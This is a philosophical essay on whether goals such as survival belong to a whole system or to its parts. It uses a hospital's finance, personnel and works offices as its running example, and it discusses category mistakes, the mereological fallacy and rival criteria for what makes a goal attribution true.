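# Attributing goals to distributed systems and to their components

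## What is meant by the goal of a system and of its parts

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what something does by saying that it has a goal. People attribute goals to one another and to systems with many parts, as when they say that a firm wants to survive, an ant colony is defending its nest, or a group of AI agents is trying to finish a piece of software. Such statements appear in biology, engineering, economics and the study of organisations, and philosophers have argued for decades about what makes them true. When a system has parts, the goal might belong to the whole, to one of the parts, or to neither.

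Suppose a hospital has a finance office that keeps it solvent by pursuing unpaid bills and delaying purchases whenever the cash reserve falls below sixty days' expenses. Its personnel office replaces anyone who leaves, and its works department repairs the roof, the boilers and the lifts. Nobody has told any of these offices to keep the hospital in existence, and the founders' charter requires it only to treat the sick of the district. Yet the hospital has lasted eighty years, and it would have closed long ago without the work of the three offices. Is survival the hospital's top goal, the goal of some office, or nobody's goal?

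Writers on organisations often assume that survival is a goal of the whole organisation. *Herbert Simon on organizational decision-making for long-term survival* (Harter, 2014), a summary of lectures by the economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon, describes organisations as struggling to survive much as organisms do, and treats survival as their objective. In *Thinking in Systems*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows writes that an important function of almost every system is "to ensure its own perpetuation". She adds that a system's purposes need not be those that any single actor within it intends. If she is right on both counts, the hospital could aim at survival although none of its offices does. But she does not clearly distinguish "function", "purpose" and "goal", and the question about the hospital cannot be answered without distinguishing them.

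### Systems, components and functions

For Meadows, a system is a set of interconnected elements organised so as to achieve something, so every system has a function or purpose by definition. A football team is a system in this sense, but sand that happens to lie on a road is not. SEBoK's *System (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, lists three definitions that differ on whether a system must have a purpose. One, from an international engineering standard, requires "stated purposes", and SEBoK advises restricting it to engineered systems, which people build for somebody's benefit. Another, from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, requires only interacting elements. The newest is from INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body. Its *Definition of System* describes a system as an arrangement of parts that together show behaviour or meaning that the individual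 parts do not.

The INCOSE definition suits the hospital question best, because a definition that included purpose would give every system a goal automatically. Under the INCOSE definition, a system must behave in ways its parts do not. The hospital, for example, can stay open for eighty years, which none of its offices could do alone. But this difference in behaviour does not establish whether the hospital or its offices have goals.

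A component is one of the parts of a system, and it may be a system itself. The finance office consists of clerks, ledgers and rules, so a goal could belong to the hospital, the office or a clerk. Simon's definition of an organisation, quoted in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), helps distinguish the office's goals from the clerk's. He defines an organisation as a pattern of communications and relations among people, which provides its members with many of the goals that enter into their decisions. The clerk chases an unpaid bill because her job requires it, but she may personally want a promotion, or to be home by six. Meadows gives a similar example of a university, where a student may want good grades, a professor tenure and an administrator a balanced budget, and any of these goals can conflict with the discovery and teaching of knowledge.

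A function is what a part contributes to the whole. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* sets out three conditions for a stricter version used by biologists and philosophers of biology, which is due to Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. The part must exert a constraint that helps to maintain the organisation; the organisation must in turn maintain the part; and the organisation must be closed, which means roughly that its parts depend on one another in a loop. *Glycemia Regulation* explains a constraint as a structure that affects a process but is not changed by it over the time in question. A hospital's roof easily meets the first two conditions, since it keeps rain off the wards, one storm does not wear it away, and the works department mends it with money from the finance office. If the hospital is also closed in the required sense,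 its roof has a function, though nobody would say that it has a goal. An office might likewise contribute to the hospital's survival without aiming at it.

A goal is a condition towards which a thing directs its own behaviour, as distinct from a goal that other people have for it. In requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what a new system should do, people often talk about a system's goals, but *What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering* (2017) suggests that such a goal probably represents what someone wants the system to do. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow contrasted a clock with a torpedo. Somebody designed the clock for a purpose, but its movement doesn't work towards any final condition. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target does work towards one, so they called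 it intrinsically purposeful. By the same standard, the hospital's charter is evidence of what its founders wanted. Meadows would disregard the charter and look at what the hospital does, as she would with a government that says it cares about the environment but spends almost nothing on it.

### Top goals and self-maintenance

According to Simonsen's summary of *Administrative Behavior*, Simon thought of the means and ends in a decision as links in a hierarchical chain, which one can follow by repeatedly asking "why?" For example, a clerk chases a bill to keep the hospital solvent, and the hospital needs to be solvent to stay open. The chain may end there, or the hospital may stay open in order to treat the sick. A top goal is one that a system's other goals serve and that serves no further goal of that system; the goals below it are instrumental. If the hospital stays open for the sake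 of its patients, survival is instrumental, however much effort goes into it. A health ministry might keep the hospital open to win votes, but winning votes is then the ministry's goal and adds no link to the hospital's own chain.

The philosopher Dennett observed in *True Believers* (1981) that when we ask why a person wants something, survival usually ends the questioning, because nobody needs an ulterior motive for wanting to go on living. But his list of such basic desires also includes food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, so a system can evidently have several goals that need no further reason, with no single goal above them all. It is also not obvious that survival is the top goal of corporations, where one would most expect it to be. Meadows argues in her essay *Leverage Points* that profit, which most corporations would name as their goal, is only a condition of staying in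 the game. She thinks their goal is to grow and to bring customers, suppliers and regulators under control. This shields the corporation from uncertainty, she explains, which sounds much like survival again.

Self-maintenance is a system's activity of keeping itself in existence by repairing, replacing or regulating its own parts. Whether it is also a goal of the system is a separate question. What the activity preserves cannot be the particular people and bricks, because General Motors and the US Congress, as Meadows notes, keep their identity through a complete change of members, provided that the connections and purposes stay intact. Montévil and Mossio (2020), in *The Identity of Organisms in Scientific Practice*, distinguish two ways of saying that something is the same organism: by its history and descent, or by the relations between its parts. If a merger turned the hospital's building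 into an outpatient clinic, the hospital might count as surviving by its history but not by its internal relations. Anyone who says that the hospital aims to survive should therefore specify which kind of survival they mean.

An autonomous system, in the sense relevant here, is one whose parts depend on one another for their continued existence and together maintain the whole. The idea goes back to the biologist Francisco Varela. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* quotes his definition, in which the processes in such a system depend on each other for their own generation and make up a recognisable unity. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* argues that two parts that affect each other form a closed organisation only if they also jointly produce and maintain the conditions of their own operation. If a hospital's finance office cuts the budget of a ward that has overspent, and the ward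 then spends less, there is only feedback between them. The hospital comes closer to a closed organisation if the finance office pays the roofers, the roofers maintain the finance office's roof, and the personnel office recruits accountants and roofers and is itself paid by the finance office.

Closure does not require isolation. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, stresses that autonomous systems stay open to matter from outside. It contrasts organisms with a flame, which has a stable shape but does not produce or repair what holds it in that shape. The hospital falls somewhere between the two and is autonomous to a degree at best. It replaces its staff and repairs its buildings, but universities train its surgeons and a legislature wrote the law under which it operates.

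Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana also described autonomy as "subordinating all changes to the maintenance of the organization". This puts maintenance at the top by definition, but does not by itself show that maintenance is the system's top *goal*. The definition describes how changes in the system depend on one another, and *A Matter of Time* explicitly holds that closure alone is not agency.

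In writing on AI and robotics, "autonomous" usually means working without supervision instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) characterises autonomy as the ability to operate independent of human intervention or guidance, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, reports that even a simple thermostat can count as an autonomous agent on such a definition. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy*, distinguish behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy, which is the self-maintaining kind. Either can occur without the other. A thermostat runs unattended for years but cannot replace a worn spring, while the hospital may have government inspectors in the building every week and still maintain itself. The word is ambiguous when applied to AI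 agents, because some researchers now use it of them in the biological sense. *OpenLife* (2026), a project in artificial life, calls an agent autonomous in a life-like way when its own activity contributes to its continued existence.

### Three readings of "has a goal"

Defining a goal as a condition towards which a thing directs its behaviour leaves the word "directs" unexplained, and there are three common ways of reading it. On the representation reading, a thing has a goal when some state inside it encodes that goal and guides what it does. On the regulation reading, it has a goal when it restores a certain condition after disturbances. On the prediction reading, it has a goal when treating it as a rational agent with that goal predicts its behaviour well. Which reading gives the correct account of what makes a goal attribution true has long been disputed, but the hospital example shows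 that they can lead to different attributions.

Someone who holds the representation reading will look for the hospital's goals in its job descriptions, ledgers and minutes, and ask the staff what they have in mind. The finance office has a sixty-day reserve and the personnel office has a list of vacancies, but nothing represents the hospital's survival. On this reading, solvency is a goal of the finance office, but no one has survival as a goal. If a director resolved to keep the hospital open whatever happened, survival would be a represented goal of the director, and arguably of the hospital as well if the resolve steered what the hospital did.

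On the regulation reading, the evidence for a goal is that the hospital recovered each time from floods, waves of resignations and bad years. No office could have managed this alone, since each deals with only some of these problems. Survival looks like a goal of the whole hospital and of none of its offices. Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably have hesitated, however, because they required behaviour to be controlled by the margin of error, the distance between the present state and the goal. The offices measure cash, vacancies and leaks, but nobody measures how far the hospital is from closure. Whether survival counts as a goal on the regulation reading therefore depends on whether it is enough that a condition is restored, or whether something must also register departures from that condition.

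On the prediction reading, one can attribute a goal without knowing anything about the offices. Dennett's procedure is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. He applies this even to a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. An outsider who supposes that the hospital wants to survive will correctly expect it to cut costs in a lean year, replace a surgeon who dies and rebuild after a fire, so on this reading survival is the hospital's goal. Whether it is the top goal depends on what we predict the hospital would do when its goals conflict. For example, survival ranks above care if the hospital would turn away its costliest patients to avoid closing.

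Researchers disagree even about what a successful prediction would establish. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical treatment, regards attributing goals and beliefs to a system as an optional perspective that an observer can take alongside a mechanistic description of its internal states. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) cautions that the goals people use to describe a system's behaviour may not actually determine it. Dennett makes the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in abundance by attributing beliefs and goals to it is a believer in the fullest sense.

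### Why the answer matters

Suppose a new law withdraws the licence of every hospital without an emergency ward, and this hospital has none. An observer who has always predicted its behaviour well by assuming that it wants to survive will expect it to open one. An observer who knows the three offices will expect nothing to happen until the inspectors arrive, because none of the offices is responsible for licences. The two observers' predictions had matched in every earlier case. The LessWrong post *grokking the intentional stance* makes the general point that a model of a system's goals that must hold up in unfamiliar situations should mirror, as closely as possible, the causal dynamics that produce the behaviour.

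Researchers disagree about where to look for those causes. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello 2026) reports an objection by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, who deny that it is "a well-formed causal statement" to say that a whole system regulates some process. They argue that in organisms, specific parts such as neurons or genes always do the controlling. If someone says that a hospital shut its maternity ward in order to survive, DiFrisco and Gawne would presumably want to know which office made the decision and what it was responding to. That is a reasonable question, but the answer is not always a single office. When the hospital survives because three offices each attend to something other than its survival, an explanation has to mention all three and how they depend on one another.

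The same difference determines what one would have to change. Meadows points out that anyone who wants a warmer room knows to change the thermostat setting, which is the goal of that small loop. The goals of an entire system are harder to find, and the people who serve them often do not recognise them. Suppose the health ministry wants the hospital to close in an orderly way. If survival is a goal that the director has set and the staff follow, the ministry can persuade the director or appoint another. Meadows notes that replacing the people in a system normally changes little, except at the top, where one person can sometimes change the goal of the whole system. If survival results from the routines of the three offices, a new director who leaves those routines alone will not stop the offices from filling vacancies and mending the roof. The ministry would have to change the offices' instructions,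 for instance by telling the personnel office to stop replacing staff who leave. The hospital would eventually close as its posts emptied. This would show that the personnel office had a function in the hospital's survival, but not that the office, or any other part of the hospital, had survival as its goal.

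## Category mistakes and other errors about parts and wholes

A philosopher might object that looking for survival among the goals of the hospital's offices is a category mistake. On this view, asking whether the finance office wants the hospital to survive confuses two kinds of thing, and the confusion has to be corrected because inspecting the office won't resolve it. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), used the term "category mistake" for treating facts of one logical type as if they belonged to another. A concept's logical type, in his sense, is the set of ways in which one can legitimately use it.

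In Ryle's best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. Someone has to explain that the university is the way these are organised, not another institution alongside them. In another example, a foreigner watching cricket learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, and complains that nobody is left to contribute the famous team spirit. Ryle answers that team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players perform these tasks, and that a man who bowls keenly is not doing two things. Ryle thought that Descartes and his followers made the same kind of mistake about the mind by treating it as a second thing attached to the body.

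### Four errors about the hospital

Suppose that Ryle's visitor watches the hospital's three offices at work and then asks which department does the surviving. He is looking for the system's goal as if it were another part. No such department exists, and the hospital doesn't need one, because its self-maintenance consists of what the three offices do and how their work fits together. In this respect survival resembles the university more than team spirit, since bored clerks and roofers could keep the hospital open just as long. Correcting the visitor's mistake doesn't tell him whether the hospital aims at survival, because a thing can last for eighty years without aiming to.

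An accountant makes a different error if he reasons that because the hospital aims to survive, its finance office must aim to survive too. This is the fallacy of division, the inference that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Strictly, he has concluded that the office aims at its own survival, which may well be false, since the clerks might willingly cooperate with a plan to hand their work to an outside firm. People more often conclude that the office aims at the *hospital's* survival. That does not follow either, though it could still be true.

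The fallacy of composition is to assume that whatever is true of the parts must be true of the whole. Suppose every nurse, clerk and surgeon wants the hospital to stay open, but each is waiting for the others to accept a pay cut. It doesn't follow that the hospital is directing any of its behaviour towards staying open. The negative version of the fallacy matters more for the question of top goals. It is to conclude that the hospital cannot have survival as its goal because no office has that goal, which is like arguing that nothing made of atoms is alive because no atom is. Some properties do carry over from parts to wholes. If every department is in Leeds, so is the hospital. Whether goals carry over depends on what a goal is, which the form of the argument cannot settle.

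Finally, an auditor might go through the filing cabinets, find no document that mentions survival, and conclude that the hospital has no such goal. He assumes that a goal must be stored in one place. Even the representation reading, on which some inner state must encode the goal, does not obviously support this assumption. Each office might keep only its own page of the hospital's flood plan. Together the pages would describe how to keep the hospital open through a flood, even if nobody had ever read all of them. On the regulation reading, the hospital might have the goal without any such pages.

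### Which attributions fail by type

Of these errors, only the search for an extra department is a category mistake in Ryle's sense. The sentence "The finance office wants the hospital to survive" does not involve such a search, but it might still be defective in the way "The number two is blue" is. To find out, we need an account of what is wrong with sentences of that kind.

Ryle thought category mistakes were meaningless, and he hoped to dissolve philosophical puzzles by showing that the sentences that stated them were category mistakes. Most philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s agreed that category mistakes are meaningless, and most linguists apparently still do. The view is attractive partly because sentences like "The number two is blue" sound like nonsense. It also gives us a simple definition of category mistakes, if they are the only sentences that are grammatical but meaningless.

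Ofra Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives several reasons to doubt that category mistakes are meaningless. "The thing I am thinking about is green" sounds odd if the speaker is thinking about the number two and normal if she is thinking about a pen. But the sentence's meaning doesn't depend on what she is thinking about, so if it is meaningful in one case it is meaningful in both. "John dreamt that the number two is green" is also meaningful, which is hard to explain if "the number two is green" is not. The most serious difficulty, according to a review of Magidor's 2013 book, *Category Mistakes*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, concerns how sentences get their meanings from their words. Rules that give a meaning to "The desk is green" and "Two is prime" will tend to give one to "Two is green" as well. Defenders of the meaninglessness view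 can answer that not every grammatical combination of meaningful words has to be meaningful, but they then need rules that pick out the combinations that are.

Magidor's own explanation is that category mistakes have a false presupposition. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, which the number two doesn't have. Category mistakes seem to follow the usual pattern of presuppositions, in which the oddity survives negation but not the addition of a suitable condition. "The number two isn't green" is as odd as "The number two is green", whereas "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" is a strange thing to say, but one can make sense of it.

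The linguist Nicholas Asher also explains category mistakes as presupposition failures, but he thinks the presuppositions concern very general types, so "is green" would presuppose that its subject is a concrete object. Magidor replies that a philosopher could remark that afterimages have colours too, and that this afterimage, for instance, is green. Nobody would find the remark odd, although an afterimage is not a concrete object. Her own account is incomplete, because "The king of France is bald" has a false presupposition but is not a category mistake. Something more must distinguish category mistakes from other presupposition failures.

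The same tests work on sentences about goals. "The roof wants the hospital to survive" is odd, and "The roof does not want the hospital to survive" is just as odd. When "wants" doesn't mean "needs", it seems to presuppose a subject with wants or aims of some kind, and a roof has none. Such sentences are equally odd when they are about the cash reserve or the list of vacancies. But a disgruntled surgeon might say "The finance office doesn't want the hospital to survive, it only wants the bills paid", and a clerk might dispute it, and both would be making sense. If the head of finance told her staff to put the hospital's survival before the sixty-day reserve, and they did so, the office would probably want the hospital to survive. Someone who denies that the actual office wants this is therefore reporting a fact about the office, not correcting a category mistake.

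Someone might claim that survival is a goal of a whole hospital but of none of its offices. If it were meaningless to say that an office has this goal, it would be equally meaningless to say that the office lacks it, so the second half of the claim would be meaningless too. On Magidor's account, the denial would at best be as odd as the assertion. Anyone who dismisses the attribution as a category mistake therefore cannot also present its denial as a discovery about the office.

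"The hospital wants to survive" passes the tests too. A natural reply is, "No, it doesn't, the trustees have voted to wind it up." The sentence would fail if "the hospital" meant the building, but people move easily between the building and the organisation. They say the hospital on Mill Street wants to hire two nurses, much as they say, in one of Magidor's examples, that the book on the shelf is verbose.

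Passing the tests does not prove that organisations have goals, however. One version of the presuppositional account depends on what the people in a conversation take for granted, and people who talk about hospitals usually take for granted that organisations have aims. Another version requires the presupposition to be true. A sceptic can say that hospitals have no aims, whatever people assume, and that all such talk is figurative, like a waiter's remark that the ham sandwich left without paying. But then "The hospital wants to hire two nurses" fails for the same reason. The sceptic's objection applies to every goal attributed to an organisation, not just survival, and to defend it he needs an account of what makes any goal attribution true.

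### Bennett and Hacker on brains and persons

A well-known argument about the brain would rule out some attributions to parts on principle. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accuse many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", mereology being the theory of parts and wholes. The supposed fallacy is to ascribe to the brain attributes that one can intelligibly ascribe only to the whole animal. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, deny that it makes sense to say that a brain thinks, knows or wants anything. They credit Anthony Kenny with pointing out the error in 1971, and they trace a related point back to Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man pities or learns with his soul than that his soul does so. Their argument has roughly these steps:

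1. It makes sense to ascribe a psychological attribute to a thing only if it makes sense to describe that thing as behaving in ways that exhibit the attribute.
2. It makes no sense to describe a brain, or a part of one, as behaving in such ways.
3. So it makes no sense to ascribe psychological attributes, including wants, to a brain or its parts.
4. Words that make no sense cannot express a truth, and what does not express a truth cannot explain anything.
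5. So nobody can explain what an animal does by saying that its brain wants something.

They draw on Wittgenstein for the first premise, and insist that it is not behaviourism, because an animal can be in pain without showing it. To support the second, they describe a small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it. This shows that she thinks the cat is there, but no part of her brain can go and look for the cat or look puzzled when it has gone.

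Their example for the last two steps comes from patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres. The neuroscientists Sperry and Gazzaniga explained the patients' odd behaviour in experiments by saying that one hemisphere does not know what the other can see. Bennett and Hacker think that the severed connection and the hemispheres' different functions explain part of the behaviour, and that talking about what a hemisphere knows adds nothing.

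In *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, Smit and Hacker accept that some properties of wholes also belong to parts, since a leg can hurt. Their point applies beyond minds, since a clock keeps time but its cogs do not, and an aeroplane flies but its engines do not. They concede that the mereological fallacy is loosely named, because saying that a brain wants something is not an argument, though it can lead to invalid arguments. The fallacy of division, by contrast, is a faulty inference and can occur even when every sentence in it makes sense.

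The first premise is the most disputable. *Do Brains Think?* contrasts it with the view of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that the truth of a single statement can be split into a linguistic part and a factual part. If Quine is right, discoveries about the brain could give scientists a reason to change what counts as a sign of wanting. Bennett and Hacker allow that people could adopt a new convention of calling a brain "conscious" when it is in a certain state, but they see no use for such a convention.

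Even if every premise is true, the argument about brains does not apply to offices. The second premise excludes brains because they cannot do the relevant things, but a finance office writes letters, delays purchases, argues at budget meetings and gives reasons when asked. If it wanted the hospital to survive, it could show this by giving up part of its reserve to repair the operating theatre. A clerk is also a part of the hospital, and she wants things in the fullest sense. So a part can have a goal, and whether it does depends on what it can do.

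Bennett and Hacker would presumably deny that the boiler-room thermostat wants anything, since they hold that even computers do not literally remember or calculate. The hospital itself is harder to classify. It negotiates, refuses and apologises through its staff, and it is unclear whether this resembles the behaviour of a living creature closely enough to satisfy their first premise. The hospital as a whole stays open, just as the aeroplane as a whole flies, but the aeroplane doesn't want to fly, so the comparison doesn't show whether the hospital wants to stay open.

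### Simpler goals and literal goals in the parts

Dennett (2007), whose intentional stance the prediction reading follows, defended the neuroscientists in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*. He agreed that attributing fully fledged beliefs, decisions or desires to a brain would be a mistake. But he thought that parts of the brain engage in processes so similar to guessing and deciding that scientists may stretch the words to cover them. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she understands much about doctors, and a part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Dennett had earlier distinguished explanations of what a person does from explanations of what happens in the person's parts, a distinction that Hornsby (2000) defends in *Personal and sub-personal*. He now claimed that psychological words remain useful in explanations of the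 parts, because they help researchers form hypotheses and break complicated phenomena into manageable pieces.

Bennett and Hacker answer that the child shows her half-formed belief in what she says and does, and that a part of a brain shows no such behavior. They also object that nobody knows what follows from a "sort of" belief, such as whether it gives the brain part a reason to act or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

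This is a fair complaint about a bare "sort of", but with goals we can often say exactly what the simpler version involves. Suppose that a program replaces the finance office's purchasing clerk and holds back orders whenever the reserve falls below sixty days' expenses. It has a target, a measurement and a means of correction, but it cannot weigh solvency against patient care or think of asking the ministry for a loan. If someone says that the program has solvency as its goal in this reduced sense, we can infer that it will hold back orders the next time the reserve falls too low, but not that it will look for new sources of money.

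Dennett's reply therefore allows the parts of a system to have goals, but these are the parts' own goals. The program's simple goal is solvency, not a weaker version of the hospital's goal of surviving. One could accept everything Dennett says about parts and still hold that no component of the hospital aims at the hospital's survival.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further than Dennett. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she argues that when biologists say that neurons prefer something or that fruit flies decide, we should take the words literally and in the same sense as when we apply them to people. Part of her case is that researchers successfully apply mathematical models of human decision-making to much simpler creatures, including fruit flies. If she is right, we can drop the "sort of", and whether a given component has a goal becomes a scientific question. A shared model may not establish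 a shared psychological state, since the same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit. But even someone who agrees with Figdor must examine the finance office before saying that it wants the hospital to survive, because her view expands the class of things that could have goals without justifying the inference that parts share the goal of the whole.

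### The regress of goal-holding parts

Suppose someone says that a hospital aims to survive because its board has that aim, that the board has it because the chairman does, and that the chairman has it because something in his brain wants the hospital to survive. Each step explains a goal by finding the same goal in something smaller. Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, or little man, and object that explaining his goal in the same way would require another little man inside him.

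We can turn this objection into a short proof. Assume that anything with a goal has it because one of its parts has the same goal. If the hospital aims at survival, then some part of it does, and some part of that part, and so on without end. But nothing contains an endless series of ever smaller parts that could have goals. So if goals exist, the assumption must be false, and a whole can in principle have a goal that none of its parts has. This does not show that the hospital is such a whole, because the series might stop at the chairman, who wants the hospital to survive although none of his brain cells does.

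Dennett avoids the regress by making the parts progressively simpler. According to Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, Dennett attributes ever simpler psychological capacities to ever less intelligent homunculi, and gradually replaces the psychological descriptions with non-psychological ones. In the hospital, the work of surviving divides into staying solvent, filling posts and mending the building. Staying solvent divides into billing and purchasing. Billing comes down to sending a reminder after thirty days, which only requires comparing two dates. The regress stops because each part has a narrower task than the whole it belongs to, and it would start again if each part had to have the whole's goal.

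Bennett and Hacker would still object to using psychological words for parts at any level, at least in the case of a brain. Keestra and Cowley (2011) also object, but for a different reason. They think psychological concepts do not suit the mere components of a mechanism, and that scientists should develop another vocabulary for them. In the hospital example, "The program holds back orders when the reserve falls below sixty days' expenses" explains what happens as well as "The program wants the hospital to stay solvent", and it is harder to misread as a claim about survival.

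Organisations complicate Dennett's picture because their parts do not become steadily simpler. The clerk who sends out the reminders is far more intelligent than her task requires, and she may fervently want the hospital to last for ever. But only her task has to be simple for the regress to stop. If she only follows the routine, her wish, though real, does not help keep the hospital open, because a program that compares dates could send the reminders with the same result.

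## What makes a goal attribution true

Anyone who says that hospitals really have aims, or that they don't, needs an account of what makes a goal attribution true. The usual candidates are the representation, regulation and prediction readings. All three agree that a woman who crosses the road to post a letter has a goal. She has the postbox in mind, she steps round a parked car to reach it, and she does what one would predict of somebody with that aim. Those who defend one reading often claim that it defines what it is to have a goal. This makes the readings rival criteria, because they disagree about thermostats, spiders and tadpoles.

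### Goals as encoded states

The representation criterion requires an inner state, not necessarily a conscious one, that encodes the goal and guides behaviour. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes one way this can work, in which the system compares the inner state with its actual state and then changes the actual state to match the goal.

The best argument for this criterion is that behaviour alone does not determine the goal. A salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. It will never arrive, and no signal from the stream can be guiding it, but it still seems right to say that it is going there. An encoded goal explains this, because the encoding exists in the fish even if the stream no longer exists. It also means that a present state of the salmon causes the journey, not a future event.

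The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to a similar view, on which an evolved genetic program guides the behaviour. He argued that nobody observes the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha answers that Nagel confuses how we can tell that a thing has a goal with what makes it true that it has one. Similarly, people could recognise gold by its colour long before they knew that its atoms are what make it gold.

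A thermostat seems to pass this test. The position of its dial encodes twenty degrees, a metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, and the boiler runs until the room reaches the set temperature. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's stricter criteria, which Okasha reports, require an animal's action to depend both on whether the animal currently wants the outcome and on whether the action still produces it. If a rat keeps pressing a lever after experimenters have made the food unattractive, it is acting from habit. A thermostat would fail the second requirement, because if someone wired it to a cooler instead of a boiler, it would keep chilling a cold room. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict even for animals, so whether a thermostat passes depends on how much one requires of a representation.

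Goals encoded across many parts are a harder case. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to a thousand simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's numerical weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same goal with very different weights. But a network's weights determine what it does with any input, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, their weights must differ in some way that the classifiers failed to find. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' own biases may be responsible.

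Someone who accepts scattered encodings must still distinguish them from mere dispositions. The shape of a bowl determines where a marble comes to rest, but nobody thinks the bowl represents its lowest point. One way to distinguish them is that a representation can be mistaken, or can stand for something absent, as the salmon's does. The scattered pages of the hospital's flood plan meet this condition because they describe a flood that may never come. The offices' readiness to fill posts and mend roofs does not meet it, at least not as a representation of survival.

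The criterion also excludes some things that seem to have goals. *Portia* spiders appear to study the terrain and plan a detour before they walk round an obstacle and lose sight of their prey. Experiments showed that they instead follow a simple rule, turning according to whether they see horizontal lines. A defender will count this in the criterion's favour, because the spiders only seemed to have a plan. Mice are a harder case for the defender. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work on mouse brains which found that the animals encode their progress through a task, and argue that a mouse need not represent the goal itself to reach it. The defender could answer that encoding progress requires encoding, at least implicitly, the goal it is progress towards.

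### Goals as regulated outcomes

Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that the phrase was vague. They made it more exact by requiring negative feedback, their term for control by the margin of error. This let them explain some failures as well as successes. A machine that overcorrects swings more and more widely and misses its target. Similarly, a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water moves his hand in growing arcs until the water spills.

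Nagel named two behavioural signs of a goal, persistence and plasticity. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defines persistence as a tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance, and plasticity as a tendency to reach that trajectory from different starting points. Nagel's example was the water content of the blood, which stays near 90 per cent in mammals. When it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

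The main attraction of the regulation criterion is its breadth. It can apply to a tadpole's reliable development into a frog, even though Nagel saw nothing in the tadpole's genes that resembles a belief or a desire. The criterion also lets researchers discover goals by experiment. The philosopher Larry Wright described plankton that rise and sink during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Researchers can use artificial lamps to confirm that the plankton are responding to light. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks the movement more likely helps them avoid predators. Either way, the plankton regulate the light, and the benefit is something else. The hospital's survival might likewise be only a benefit of what its offices regulate.

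Unfortunately, a marble in a bowl also shows persistence and plasticity. It reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, shows how hard it is to exclude the marble without excluding genuine cases. Nagel accepted that it had to be excluded, because otherwise nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be superfluous. He proposed that several independent variables must govern a goal-directed system, and Bedau considers what this might mean:

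- Perhaps the system needs any two independent variables. Then a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature alters its length while gravity pulls on the bob.
- Perhaps it needs two independent forces that restore the goal state. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has those.
- If the two restoring forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the blood.
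- If the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbances, the condition excludes most genuine cases, since a working regulator matches its corrections to the disturbances.

Nagel later required that the match result from the system's own construction and not just from laws of nature. The governor of a steam engine passes this test, because disconnecting it makes the spread of its arms independent of the engine's speed. But the marble also passes, because it no longer returns to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl. Requiring a complicated connection between disturbance and correction doesn't help either. Bedau's example of a very complicated system without a goal is a pendulum with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose temperature varies with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

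Bedau concludes that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl is not goal-directed because it has no value for anyone. If a creature had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the same movement would benefit the creature and would be part of a goal-directed system. This account explains why the marble has no goal, but some people pursue feuds that benefit nobody, including themselves, and they still seem to have goals.

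There are at least three other ways to exclude the marble. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if the thing itself supplied the energy for it, which a marble does not. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a vulture soaring towards a carcass surely has a goal. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* treats going round obstacles as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour, even when this means temporarily moving away from the goal. A marble never does this, and may get stuck in a dent halfway down the bowl. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as temporary attractors, states towards which behaviour tends, but they derive the standards for success and failure from a living system's self-maintenance, and rolling downhill does nothing to maintain a marble.

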